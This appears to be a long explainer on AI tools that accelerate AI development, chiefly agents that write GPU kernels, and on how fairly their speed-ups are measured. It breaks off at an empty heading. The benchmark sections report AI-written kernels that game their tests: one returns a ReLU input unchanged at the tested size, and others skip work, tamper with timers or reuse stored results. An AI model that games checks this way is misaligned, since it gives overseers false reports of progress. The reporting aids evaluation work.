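# Narrow AI tools that speed up AI development, and whether their gains compound

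## What is a narrow AI accelerator, and what would compounding mean?

A narrow AI accelerator is an AI tool that speeds up one bounded part of the work of building AI systems. One such tool rewrites low-level code so that a chip finishes the same calculation sooner. Another tries out many small programs in search of a better algorithm. Others cut the cost of running a finished model, write new tests for models, or probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Engineers also use "AI accelerator" to mean a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. A narrow accelerator is software, though it usually runs on such a chip.

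People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether the gains from these tools stay local or compound, partly because "compound" can refer to at least four different claims.

"Narrow" describes the job an AI tool does, and the model that does it may be quite general. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better programs, relies on general-purpose language models. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on using AI in computer systems research, shows where the boundary of a job can lie. It divides such research into five stages, from choosing a problem to writing the paper, and automates two of them, searching for a solution and evaluating it. People still choose the problem and build the simulator or test system used to compare the AI's solutions. A fully automated AI researcher, which several companies hope to build, would do all of this and would no longer be narrow.

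### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

Both run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one of these chips. A few operations take up most of a language model's running time, so the speed and cost of the whole system often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of the hardware, as Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards Automated Kernel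 Generation in the Era of LLMs*.

Development starts with research experiments. Researchers come up with ideas, design experiments to test them, run the experiments and analyse the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use these four activities to describe AI research and development in general. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. These are rough estimates from three companies, and they measure spending, so they count idle chips the same as busy ones. Even so, a tool that helped only with the final run would affect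 a small part of this spending.

That final run begins with pretraining, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A verifier checks each rollout automatically, for example by running the program against a set of tests, and the training procedure then makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Where no automatic check exists, human ratings can take its place. The model must produce rollouts before it can learn from them, so much of this training stage is inference. Narrow accelerators also have verifiers,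 which automatically check that a candidate kernel or program is correct and measure how good it is.

Developers evaluate the model throughout development, alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and also test for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. They release the model as part of a product with filters, tools and an interface, and continue to monitor it. They may also deploy it inside the company, where it can help build the next model.

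The five kinds of narrow accelerator enter this process at different points.

| Tool | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation | Writes faster kernels | Every stage that runs on GPUs, from small experiments to serving users |
| Code search | Program search: a model proposes programs, a verifier scores them, and the best become the starting point for new proposals. Repository search: a model finds the relevant files and functions in an existing body of code | Research experiments and the software that runs training |
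| Inference efficiency | Gets more output from the same chips | Rollouts in reinforcement learning, evaluation, use after release |
| Benchmark generation | Writes new test tasks and ways to score them | Evaluation; some tasks can also serve in reinforcement learning |
| Safety evaluation | Designs, runs or scores tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Evaluation, before release and during internal use |

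The outputs on this list vary a great deal in how easily they can be checked. For a kernel, a program can compare the numerical results with a known answer and time the run, at least in principle. There is no comparably simple test of whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Safety is harder still to check, because a model may hide its misbehaviour, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking is easy, as in making inference more efficient, and less where it is hard, as in designing new architectures. They reason from first principles and call for data on the question.

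Such tools predate language models. In the 2010s, compiler frameworks such as Halide and TVM tuned kernels automatically. A programmer described the calculation, and the software tried many ways of dividing and ordering it on the chip and kept a fast one. Neural architecture search, which became popular later in the decade, used a similar loop to design networks. An algorithm proposed an architecture, trained and scored it, and used the score to pick the next. In both cases people had to define the range of options beforehand, which Yu and colleagues see as the main limit of the compiler approach. A language-model agent can write a program outside any predefined range, run it, read the error messages and timings, and try again. Most of the kernel-writing agents in Yu and colleagues' survey date from 2025 and 2026.

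### Four tests of compounding

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and one kernel accounts for 20 of them. If a tool doubles the kernel's speed, the run takes 90 days, a speed-up of 1.11 times. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still take 80 days. Pass-through is the share of a local gain that appears in the time or cost of the whole process. Here, cutting the kernel's time by 50% cut the run's time by 10%, so the pass-through is one fifth.

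A reported speed-up also depends on its baseline, the existing code or method it is measured against. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic describes giving each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The result is good evidence that the models have improved at this job, but it is no evidence about pass-through.

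Human work can limit a gain in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Stacking means that several separate gains add up in the same process. If a second tool removes 10 days during which the chips in the example stood idle, and the two savings are independent, the run drops from 90 days to 80. But if both tools cut the time a chip spends waiting for data, the second has less waiting time left to remove. Efficiency limits also cap the total gain. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double in speed, however many tools work on it.

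Authors sometimes use "compounding" for something smaller than this. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to *Barbarians at the Gate*, refers to "compounding incremental gains" when an AI tool keeps testing variations after a human researcher would have stopped. Those gains accumulate within a single search on a single problem, and the result may or may not add to what other tools achieve elsewhere.

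A gain transfers if it holds in a setting other than the one where it was found, such as a larger model, a different chip or another laboratory. Kernels tend to transfer poorly because a good one exploits the details of a particular chip and workload. Research findings can fail to transfer too. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

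A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a kernel written for one generation of GPU may shorten every training run on that generation but be useless on the next.

The last test is feedback, meaning that a gain raises the rate at which later gains are found. Some feedback nearly always exists, so the test depends on its strength. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, observe that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. Each round of that loop includes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas improved AI software can go back into research almost immediately. For a narrow accelerator, the loop is often indirect. A faster kernel frees chip time, but it does not make the model that wrote it better at writing kernels. If researchers spend that time on experiments, and the experiments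 lead to a better model, the next round of kernel writing may go faster, though each of those steps can lose part of the gain.

### A shift in the curve or a change of slope

Forecasters often express software progress as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. A faster kernel counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency if compute is measured in hours on a chip, but not if it is measured in the number of calculations, because the kernel performs the same calculations in less time.

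Steady growth of this kind is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate in their calculation at which efficiency triples every year. If a tool doubles the efficiency of the entire process once, the line moves up and then continues parallel to its old course. Every later level of efficiency arrives ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years earlier, or about seven and a half months, and this lead never grows.

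Feedback raises the growth rate. Suppose that a different tool yields no immediate jump but raises yearly growth from three times to four. After two years, efficiency is 16 times the starting level, compared with 18 times for the one-off doubling. After five years, it is 1,024 times the starting level, compared with 486. For predicting what AI systems will be able to do in five years, it is therefore more useful to know the strength of feedback than the size of any one speed-up.

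Feedback can tilt the line in this way while staff and chip numbers keep growing, and still fall well short of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without such growth. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback loop well. In a note published by METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link is how much improvements in model capability speed up algorithmic progress.

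A shift and a tilt are hard to tell apart for two reasons. First, the existing line is already made up of thousands of one-off gains that people found. A tool that only finds improvements engineers would have found in the same months anyway does not change the line, however impressive each improvement looks. Second, a run of one-off gains in quick succession steepens the line for as long as the run lasts. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect narrow tools to cause some. A spurt ends when the parts that AI does not improve come to dominate the total cost, or when the part it improves nears its ceiling.

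## How do AI systems write faster kernels?

### Why kernels are slow

A GPU can usually calculate faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs. Its main memory is large but slow compared with the small memories beside the arithmetic units. A kernel that does only a little arithmetic on each number therefore spends most of its time waiting for data.

RMSNorm is a good example. Many language models use this operation in every layer to keep their internal values in a stable range. It divides each row of a matrix by that row's root mean square. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes up 134 megabytes at two bytes per number. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can move about 3,350 gigabytes a second to or from main memory, so it needs at least 40 microseconds to read or write this matrix once.

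A simple program would use a separate kernel for each operation. One kernel reads the matrix and writes out the square of every number (80 microseconds). A second reads the squares and averages them along each row (40 microseconds). A third reads the original matrix again, divides each row by the square root of its average and writes the result (80 microseconds). The total is at least 200 microseconds, including 120 for writing the squares, reading them back and reading the original matrix a second time.

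A fused kernel does all of this in one pass. It loads a 16-kilobyte row into on-chip memory, does the arithmetic there and writes out the finished row, so the squares never reach main memory. The kernel does the same arithmetic as before, but it reads the matrix once and writes it once, which takes at least 80 microseconds.

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, timed RMSNorm at this size on an H100. PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, took 510 microseconds to run the operation as a chain of separate kernels, which presumably moves more data than the idealised chain above. A fused kernel took 96 microseconds, running at 83% of the speed that the memory allows.

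Fusion also reduces the number of kernel launches. The computer has to start each kernel separately, and every launch takes a small fixed amount of time. For a very small operation, the launch can take longer than the calculation.

Even a single kernel can leave much of a chip idle. A modern GPU has separate units for multiplying matrices, for other arithmetic and for copying data. If a kernel loads a block of data, multiplies it and only then loads the next block, each unit sits idle while another works. A better kernel loads the next block while it multiplies the current one, but this is hard to get right. After NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, programmers needed about a year to bring attention, a central operation in language models, to 37% of the chip's theoretical peak, and about another year to approach 85%, according to *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A new generation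 of GPUs arrives every year or two, so programmers have to start this work again soon after they finish it.

Engineers estimate how fast a kernel could possibly run with the roofline model:

T = max(bytes to move / memory bandwidth, calculations / peak calculation rate)

T is the shortest possible running time, and a kernel that takes time t reaches T/t of the peak. For the RMSNorm example, T is 80 microseconds. The estimate assumes the chip reads each input only once. If the on-chip memory is too small for that, even a perfect kernel will take longer than T.

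### The agent loop

Kernel engineers work largely by trial and error. They write a version, time it, keep it if it is faster, and try again. Most AI systems for writing kernels automate this loop, and AutoKernel has one of the simplest versions:

1. AutoKernel runs the whole model and records how much GPU time each kernel takes.
2. It ranks the kernels by how much the whole model stands to gain, which favours those that take up most of the running time. AutoKernel then copies the chosen kernel into its own file, along with the input sizes that the model uses.
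3. A language-model agent makes a change to that file. It works from a 909-line instruction document that suggests, for example, different block sizes or fetching data before the kernel needs it.
4. The software compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. It starts with one small input, then tries eight to ten sizes in three number formats, extreme values, repeated runs that must agree exactly, and awkward sizes such as 1,023.
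5. If the kernel passes every test, the software times it.
6. If the new kernel is more than 1% faster than the best so far, the software keeps it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
7. The loop repeats until five changes in a row have failed, the kernel has doubled in speed or reached 90% of the chip's peak, or two hours have passed. AutoKernel then moves on to the next kernel.

One round takes about 90 seconds, so a ten-hour night allows 300 to 400 attempts.

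Jaber and Jaber's timings are weak evidence for the loop, though. The speed-ups in their main results, including the one for RMSNorm, come from the starter kernels supplied with AutoKernel, so they measure the gain from fusion rather than what an agent adds overnight. Fusion did not help on a large matrix multiplication, where the AutoKernel version was 3.4 times slower than PyTorch. PyTorch uses cuBLAS for this operation, a library that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years.

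Other systems keep the same loop but change how the agent chooses what to work on, what it remembers, which language it writes in, or the model behind it. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) and *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) store every working kernel so the search can return to any of them. AccelOpt (Zhang and colleagues) also keeps notes on past optimisations. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a compact programming language and an estimate of how much speed is left to gain. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on kernel tasks.

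| Method | Source | Tasks and chip | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | Jaber and Jaber | 7 kernel types, H100 | PyTorch without fusion | RMSNorm 5.29×, large matrix multiplication 0.29× (starter kernels) |
| Tree search | Brodsky and colleagues | Kernels from four real models, GB10 | PyTorch without fusion | 14 kernels faster, the best by 2.83× |
| Search with an archive | Qu and colleagues | 209 problems, B200 | NVIDIA's optimised PyTorch version | 4.40× on average |
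| Memory of past optimisations | Zhang and colleagues | 14 kernels, Trainium 1 and 2 | Theoretical peak | From 49% to 61% and from 45% to 59% |
| Specialised language and hardware limits | Hari and colleagues | 59 problems, H100 | PyTorch | From 0.40× to 1.56× with a small model |
| Reinforcement learning | Dai and colleagues | 250 problems, H20 | torch.compile | 2.11× on average |

These results can't be used to rank the methods because the baselines differ so much. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs operations one at a time, so a fused kernel can easily beat it. Torch.compile already fuses many operations automatically, and NVIDIA's optimised version is faster still. Qu and colleagues' kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile on the team's own machines, but the same kernels were only about 4.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. Most of that gap arises because NVIDIA's baseline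 is about twice as fast as torch.compile, and some comes from the higher clock speed of the team's chips.

### Keeping slower kernels

AutoKernel throws away every version that is not faster than the last. This works for small adjustments, but a new design often starts out slower than a well-tuned old one. A simple loop would discard the new design before anyone had tuned it.

Kernel Forge therefore arranges its kernels in a tree, with each new version branching off the one it came from. To decide where to continue, it gives each branch a score and follows the lowest:

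score = L − C × √(ln N_parent / N_branch)

L is the fastest time so far in that branch, N is the number of times the search has visited the parent or the branch, and C is a constant. A slow branch with few visits can still get a low score, in which case the search returns to it. Brodsky and colleagues allowed only 50 attempts per kernel on a GB10, the GPU in a small desktop machine. They took the operations and input sizes from real models, and the software falls back to PyTorch wherever the new kernel is no faster.

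CompoundingKernel, from a team at Amazon, works on a much larger scale. The team ran more than a thousand agents at once on B200 GPUs, using SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems from real models. Each problem has its own archive, which stores every correct kernel, its timings and the kernel it was developed from. A controller agent reads the archive, picks a kernel to develop further or starts a new design, and gives each child agent one direction to follow. The child writes, compiles and times the code, and software outside the model checks whether it is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 is used for both the controller and the child agents. The agents start from a PyTorch description of the problem, without a reference kernel, although they can read the web and NVIDIA's code libraries.

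As of 11 November 2026, the team's kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline across the 209 problems on the three public leaderboards it entered. That average is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme results, and the median was 3.78. The benchmark's own site timed the kernels, and two were slower than the baseline. The benchmark's estimate for a perfect kernel is about 10 times the baseline speed on two of the leaderboards and 38 times on the third. The team reached 4.04 and 3.62 times on the first two and 9.19 times on the third, so by that estimate future searches can gain at most another factor of about 2.5 to 4 on these problems.

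One problem, a layer of a language model in a four-bit number format, shows why the archive keeps slow kernels. The search had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when the controller assigned a child to rewrite the attention step for the B200's newest matrix units. The first attempt ran at only 1.52 times the baseline. The next child found that the kernel was running out of registers, the fastest storage on the chip, and raised its speed to 7.10 times. A third child moved the new attention step into the best kernel so far, raising that kernel from 12.93 to 13.97 times. The search eventually reached 27.36 times in the team's own timings.

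For 75 of the 235 problems, the path to the best kernel included such a detour, meaning a step that built on a kernel at least 10% slower than the best at the time. The benefit seems modest. In the example, the best kernel that did not descend from the slow rewrite still reached 24.87, so the detour improved the result by about 10%. Across the four such cases that Qu and colleagues describe, which they chose to show that detours can help, the advantage ranged from 10% to 31%. These figures are rough, because a search that never tried the slow kernels would have spent its time differently.

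Gains in this system accumulate only within a single problem. The model stays fixed and each problem has its own archive, so a fast kernel for one problem does not help the agents with the next.

### Measurement as the bottleneck

Early in the CompoundingKernel run, agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each one, but the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. An agent kept its GPU reserved while code compiled on the CPU and while a command shell took 12 to 15 seconds to start. The team moved compilation out of the reserved time, sped up the shell and made a few other changes. The same GPUs then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates an hour, with the same number of agent slots.

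Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does. They made several changes at once and have not yet tested this directly by varying the number of agents, but another of their experiments supports it. On 38 problems, they compared the controller with a fixed formula for choosing the next kernel, similar to the one in Kernel Forge, and gave each 24 hours. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 problems, but it had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15 problems and behind on 23. The controller, a language model, was apparently no better than the formula at picking the next kernel, but it wasted less time between attempts.

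Other groups report the same bottleneck. In one run that Hari and colleagues examined, compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time, and calls to the language model took 21%. In AutoKernel, checking and timing take 60 of the 90 seconds. Zhang (2026), in a blog post also titled *AccelOpt*, writes that kernel profiling often slows the whole process.

A faster language model would therefore speed up these loops only a little. If the model had answered instantly, Hari and colleagues' run would have been about 1.27 times as fast, and an AutoKernel round would take 60 seconds instead of 90. A smarter model could help more, because it might need fewer attempts.

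More attempts also bring diminishing returns. In the CompoundingKernel run, the first 2% of candidates delivered 81% of the total gain in benchmark score, and the first 15% delivered 93%. Measuring candidates faster probably lets a search reach its plateau sooner without raising the final score by much.

### Memory and guidance

When each attempt uses a lot of resources, it makes sense to choose attempts more carefully. AccelOpt is designed to do this by learning from its earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues built it for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, to test whether an agent could optimize kernels without expert instructions. They chose Trainium because programmers have published far less advice about it than about GPUs.

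AccelOpt starts each round with the six best kernels so far. For each kernel, a planner agent reads the profiling results and proposes 12 changes, and an executor agent tries to write each change twice. That makes up to 144 new kernels in each of 16 rounds. A summariser agent then turns the most instructive results into short notes, each with a slow and a fast version of the relevant code. In one case, a kernel rearranged the same block of data 16 times inside a loop. The agents moved this step out of the loop, and the summariser recorded the general idea of computing a result once and reusing it. The notes go into a memory that holds up to 16 of them, including some on changes that made a kernel slower, and the planner reads them in the next round.

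The team tested AccelOpt on 14 kernels from real language-model workloads, most of them originally from Amazon's compiler. The average percentage of peak throughput rose from 49% to 61% on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Measuring against the peak avoids the problem of a weak baseline, but it also makes the gain look smaller than a typical headline speed-up. On Trainium 1, the kernels became roughly 1.2 times as fast on average. Amazon had published three versions of one operation by human experts. AccelOpt started from the slowest, at 28.4% of peak, and reached 54.6%, compared with 52.7% for the best human version.

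The notes contributed less than the search. With them, AccelOpt needed 13 rounds instead of 16 to get the same results, which cut costs by 16% to 17%. But once the system had sampled enough candidates, the notes did not significantly improve its best kernels. Using openly available models, AccelOpt matched the results of repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for a faster kernel, at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

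Some kernels hardly improved. One had reached about 82% of peak by the seventh round, which left little to gain. Another worked on blocks half as wide as the chip's matrix unit is designed for, and the agents found almost nothing that helped.

Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA designed μCUTLASS, a small language that makes each attempt at a kernel more likely to succeed. Fast GPU code often depends on CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with hundreds of settings that work only in certain combinations. A language model can easily get them wrong and waste an attempt. In μCUTLASS, most kernels take 10 to 20 lines. The agent specifies the important choices, such as the block size, the number format and which operations to fuse, and a compiler writes the full code. The compiler rejects impossible combinations with an explanation before the agent uses any GPU time. The grammar is only about 170 lines long,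 so the model can learn it from the prompt.

The agent also receives a roofline estimate of the speed limit for the problem. If its best kernel is far from the limit, the system favours ambitious changes over safe ones. Once a kernel is close to the limit, or has stopped improving, the system can use the remaining attempts elsewhere. This saved 19% to 43% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and kept at least 95% of the speed-up.

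The team tested these ideas on 59 problems from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks, with 40 attempts per problem on an H100. GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, wrote kernels that ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed when it had to write the low-level code itself. With μCUTLASS, its kernels reached 1.27 times PyTorch's speed. Adding the roofline guidance raised that to 1.56 times, which beat the larger GPT-5 working without either aid. These timings cover only the time a kernel spends running on the GPU, so they leave out any savings on launches.

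Qu and colleagues found no such benefit from guidance. In one of their tests, half of the agents had to read reference material on writing kernels, and the other half could choose whether to read it. After about 23 hours and 233 problems, the agents that had to read it had produced kernels about 2% slower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those agents also lost some machine time to a software fault, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

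The two results are compatible. Hari and colleagues' language helped the weakest of their three models most, and they allowed only 40 attempts. Qu and colleagues used a much stronger model and let it run for a day. Reading material also helps less than a compiler that prevents errors. Memory and guidance seem to matter most when the model is weak or attempts are scarce.

### Training a model to write kernels

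These systems all leave the language model unchanged. Dai and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead used reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing kernels. They started with Seed1.6, a ByteDance model that had seen very little code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of typical training data.

There are too few expert kernels to learn from, so the team generated 6,000 practice problems. A language model combined up to five standard PyTorch operations into each task, and the team removed tasks that were trivial, had random outputs or were too similar to KernelBench. Combined operations are useful practice because the best fused kernel is rarely just the best separate kernels joined together. Its parts have to share the same on-chip memory and use compatible data layouts.

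During training, the model worked as an agent that could compile, test and profile its code over as many as 150 turns. Each attempt then received one of four rewards:

- −1 if the kernel was wrong
- 1 if it was correct but not clearly faster than PyTorch
- 2 if it was more than 5% faster than PyTorch's eager mode
- 3 if it was also more than 5% faster than torch.compile

When the team rewarded the speed-up directly, the average speed-up over torch.compile was only 1.25 times, compared with 2.11 times for the four-step reward. Some kernels are much easier to speed up than others, so a direct reward lets a few easy problems dominate the training. Training was also fragile. The first attempt collapsed after 17 steps, and the team had to prepare the model with simpler kernel tasks and a selection of its own successful attempts before it could train stably.

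On KernelBench's 250 tasks, the trained model produced a correct kernel 98.8% of the time and beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks. Its average speedup of 2.11 times counts only correct kernels. Before training, the model's kernels ran at 0.69 times the speed of torch.compile, and those from Claude Opus 4.5, in the same agent loop, ran at 1.46 times. The trained model's speedup was largest, at 2.80 times, on short sequences of operations, where there is most to fuse, and smallest, at 1.52 times, on complete network components.

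Zhang had much less success training models to speed up kernels for Trainium. He and a colleague trained two open models on about 18,000 pairs of slow and fast kernels from AccelOpt's searches and about 1,000 other kernels. Using the results of one search to train the next model is close to the feedback loop that would let kernel tools improve themselves. Some of the trained versions sped up more of the 150 test kernels than the original models did, but the average speed-up on those kernels stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 times. Zhang concludes that nobody has yet found an effective way to train models for this setting. His models had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, compared with 230 billion for Seed1.6, so size may explain part of the difference in results.

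## How much of a reported kernel speed-up is real?

A speed-up is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. It can mislead if the baseline is slower than the code engineers would otherwise use, or if the new kernel skips part of the calculation.

A weak baseline can even make a slower kernel look faster. Suppose PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds to multiply two matrices of 32-bit numbers and an AI-written kernel takes 2.5, an apparent speed-up of 3.2 times. One line of code lets PyTorch use Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in recent NVIDIA GPUs, after the chip rounds the numbers to a less precise format called TF32. With that line, PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds. If the new kernel also uses TF32, the fair speed-up is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 times, meaning the kernel takes 25% longer than PyTorch.

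These timings are hypothetical, but *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this setting explains most of the difference between the speed-ups language models appear to achieve on a popular benchmark and those they achieve in a fairer test.

### What a fair measurement needs

For a fair comparison, the new kernel and the PyTorch baseline have to use the same numerical precision. A kernel that works with 16-bit numbers moves half as much data as one that works with 32-bit numbers, so it will usually be faster even if its design is no better. 16-bit numbers are often precise enough, and switching to them can be a real gain, but PyTorch can make the same switch, so that gain isn't evidence of a better kernel design.

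To check that a kernel is correct, the evaluator compares its output with PyTorch's on test inputs, which should be new to the model and vary in sign and size. The evaluator also has to allow small differences, because adding the same numbers in another order gives a slightly different result. The size of this tolerance can affect the reported speed-up. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues made it ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times, although no kernel had become faster. The average covered only correct kernels, and the share of tasks with a correct kernel had fallen from 99% to 83%, with mostly slow kernels dropping out. A speed-up therefore means little unless the pass rate is reported with it.

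Timing a GPU kernel is harder than timing an ordinary program. The CPU hands over the work and carries on without waiting, so a simple timer can stop before the GPU has finished. The first few runs are often slow, while later runs can be unrealistically fast because the data is still in the chip's cache. Clock speeds also change with heat and power. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the clock speed and runs each kernel 10 times before timing it. It then averages three trials of 50 runs, clearing the cache and copying the inputs to a new place in memory before each run.

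A faster kernel can need more memory. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' test, 28% of the correct kernels from the best model raised peak memory use. On a GPU with little free memory, such a kernel may force the user to process fewer requests at once, or may not run at all.

The last requirement is realistic tensor shapes, meaning the sizes of the matrices and other arrays that a kernel receives. A kernel can be fast for one size and slow for another. Some operations also matter far more than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, recorded what ran on clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips serving models at Alibaba. Of the 30 operations in their benchmark, five took up about 64% of the GPU time, and one form of attention took 36%. An average that counts every task equally would not reflect these differences.

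### The AI CUDA Engineer and stricter tests

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the kernels and found that they were wrong or slower than PyTorch. Sakana traced the problem to its evaluation code, which had accepted some kernels that skipped part of the calculation, and revised its claims.

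Small faults in a test do much more damage in an automated search than in ordinary software development. The search tries many kernels and keeps the fastest, and a kernel that skips part of the work is very fast. If the test accepts even a few such kernels, the search will tend to select one of them.

Evaluators have since tightened their tests. Members of the Sakana team published robust-kbench, a stricter version of the KernelBench tasks that also uses language models to check the code. The KernelBench team released a revision with larger problems and more varied random inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite an estimate by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues that the original tests overstated correctness on single operations by 31%.

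NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench has some of the most extensive checks. It runs each submission in a separate process, tests it on several sets of random inputs and confirms that nothing has altered the timing functions. A language model reads the code, and a person reviews any kernel that might become the new baseline. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimisation agent on the benchmark, these checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). The most common fault, in 259 kernels, was using a lower precision than the task required. Other kernels interfered with the timer, did some work that the timer did not record, or reused a stored result.

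### KernelBench before and after the changes

Many reported speed-ups are measured on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a model has to write faster versions of 250 pieces of PyTorch code: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In the original test, with one attempt per task, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

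Those scores are now out of date. In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, from Meta and Stanford, tested seven newer models. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks even though the rules were stricter, but it had five attempts at each task instead of one.

GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on half of the tasks under the new rules, but they were slower on average because the kernels that lost did so by more than the others won. The geometric mean of their speed-ups was 1.43 times under the original rules and 0.88 times under the new ones. The other six models ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 times. All these figures come from an H200 GPU and count the fastest correct kernel out of five.

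Zhang, Yu and colleagues made two main changes. They switched on TF32 for PyTorch and tested each kernel on four sets of inputs: the original random numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

The original inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so they could not properly test operations such as ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so for positive inputs the correct output is the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the test. The original test accepted this kernel and recorded a 374-fold speed-up, but the kernel failed on the new inputs, which included negative numbers. The new inputs also caught numerical mistakes, such as a variance formula that loses accuracy when the numbers are large.

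The effect of each change depended on the task. On short sequences of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the TF32 baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88 times, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On single operations, the new inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 times, and the TF32 baseline lowered it to 0.90.

A few faulty kernels still got through. Two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that beat PyTorch under the new rules, and the team confirmed that four used invalid shortcuts. One of the models also flagged eight kernels with incorrect algebra whose results stayed within the tolerance. By these counts, between 1% and 3% of the fast kernels would be wrong, leaving aside disputes about how a kernel should treat rare values such as infinity.

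The 0.88 figure is for 32-bit numbers, but BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically, matters more for AI development. In Yang and colleagues' traces, 19 of the 30 operations mainly use BF16. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeated their test in this format, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on short sequences and 1.12 times on complete networks, but still only 0.90 times on single operations. The researchers explain that matrix multiplication is faster in BF16, so moving data between operations takes up more of the total time, and fusion can remove much of that movement.

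Both tests ran PyTorch in eager mode, so the BF16 speed-ups would probably be smaller against torch.compile. The TF32 baseline can also be too strict, because it compares kernels that keep full 32-bit precision with PyTorch running at lower precision.

### First drafts and revised kernels

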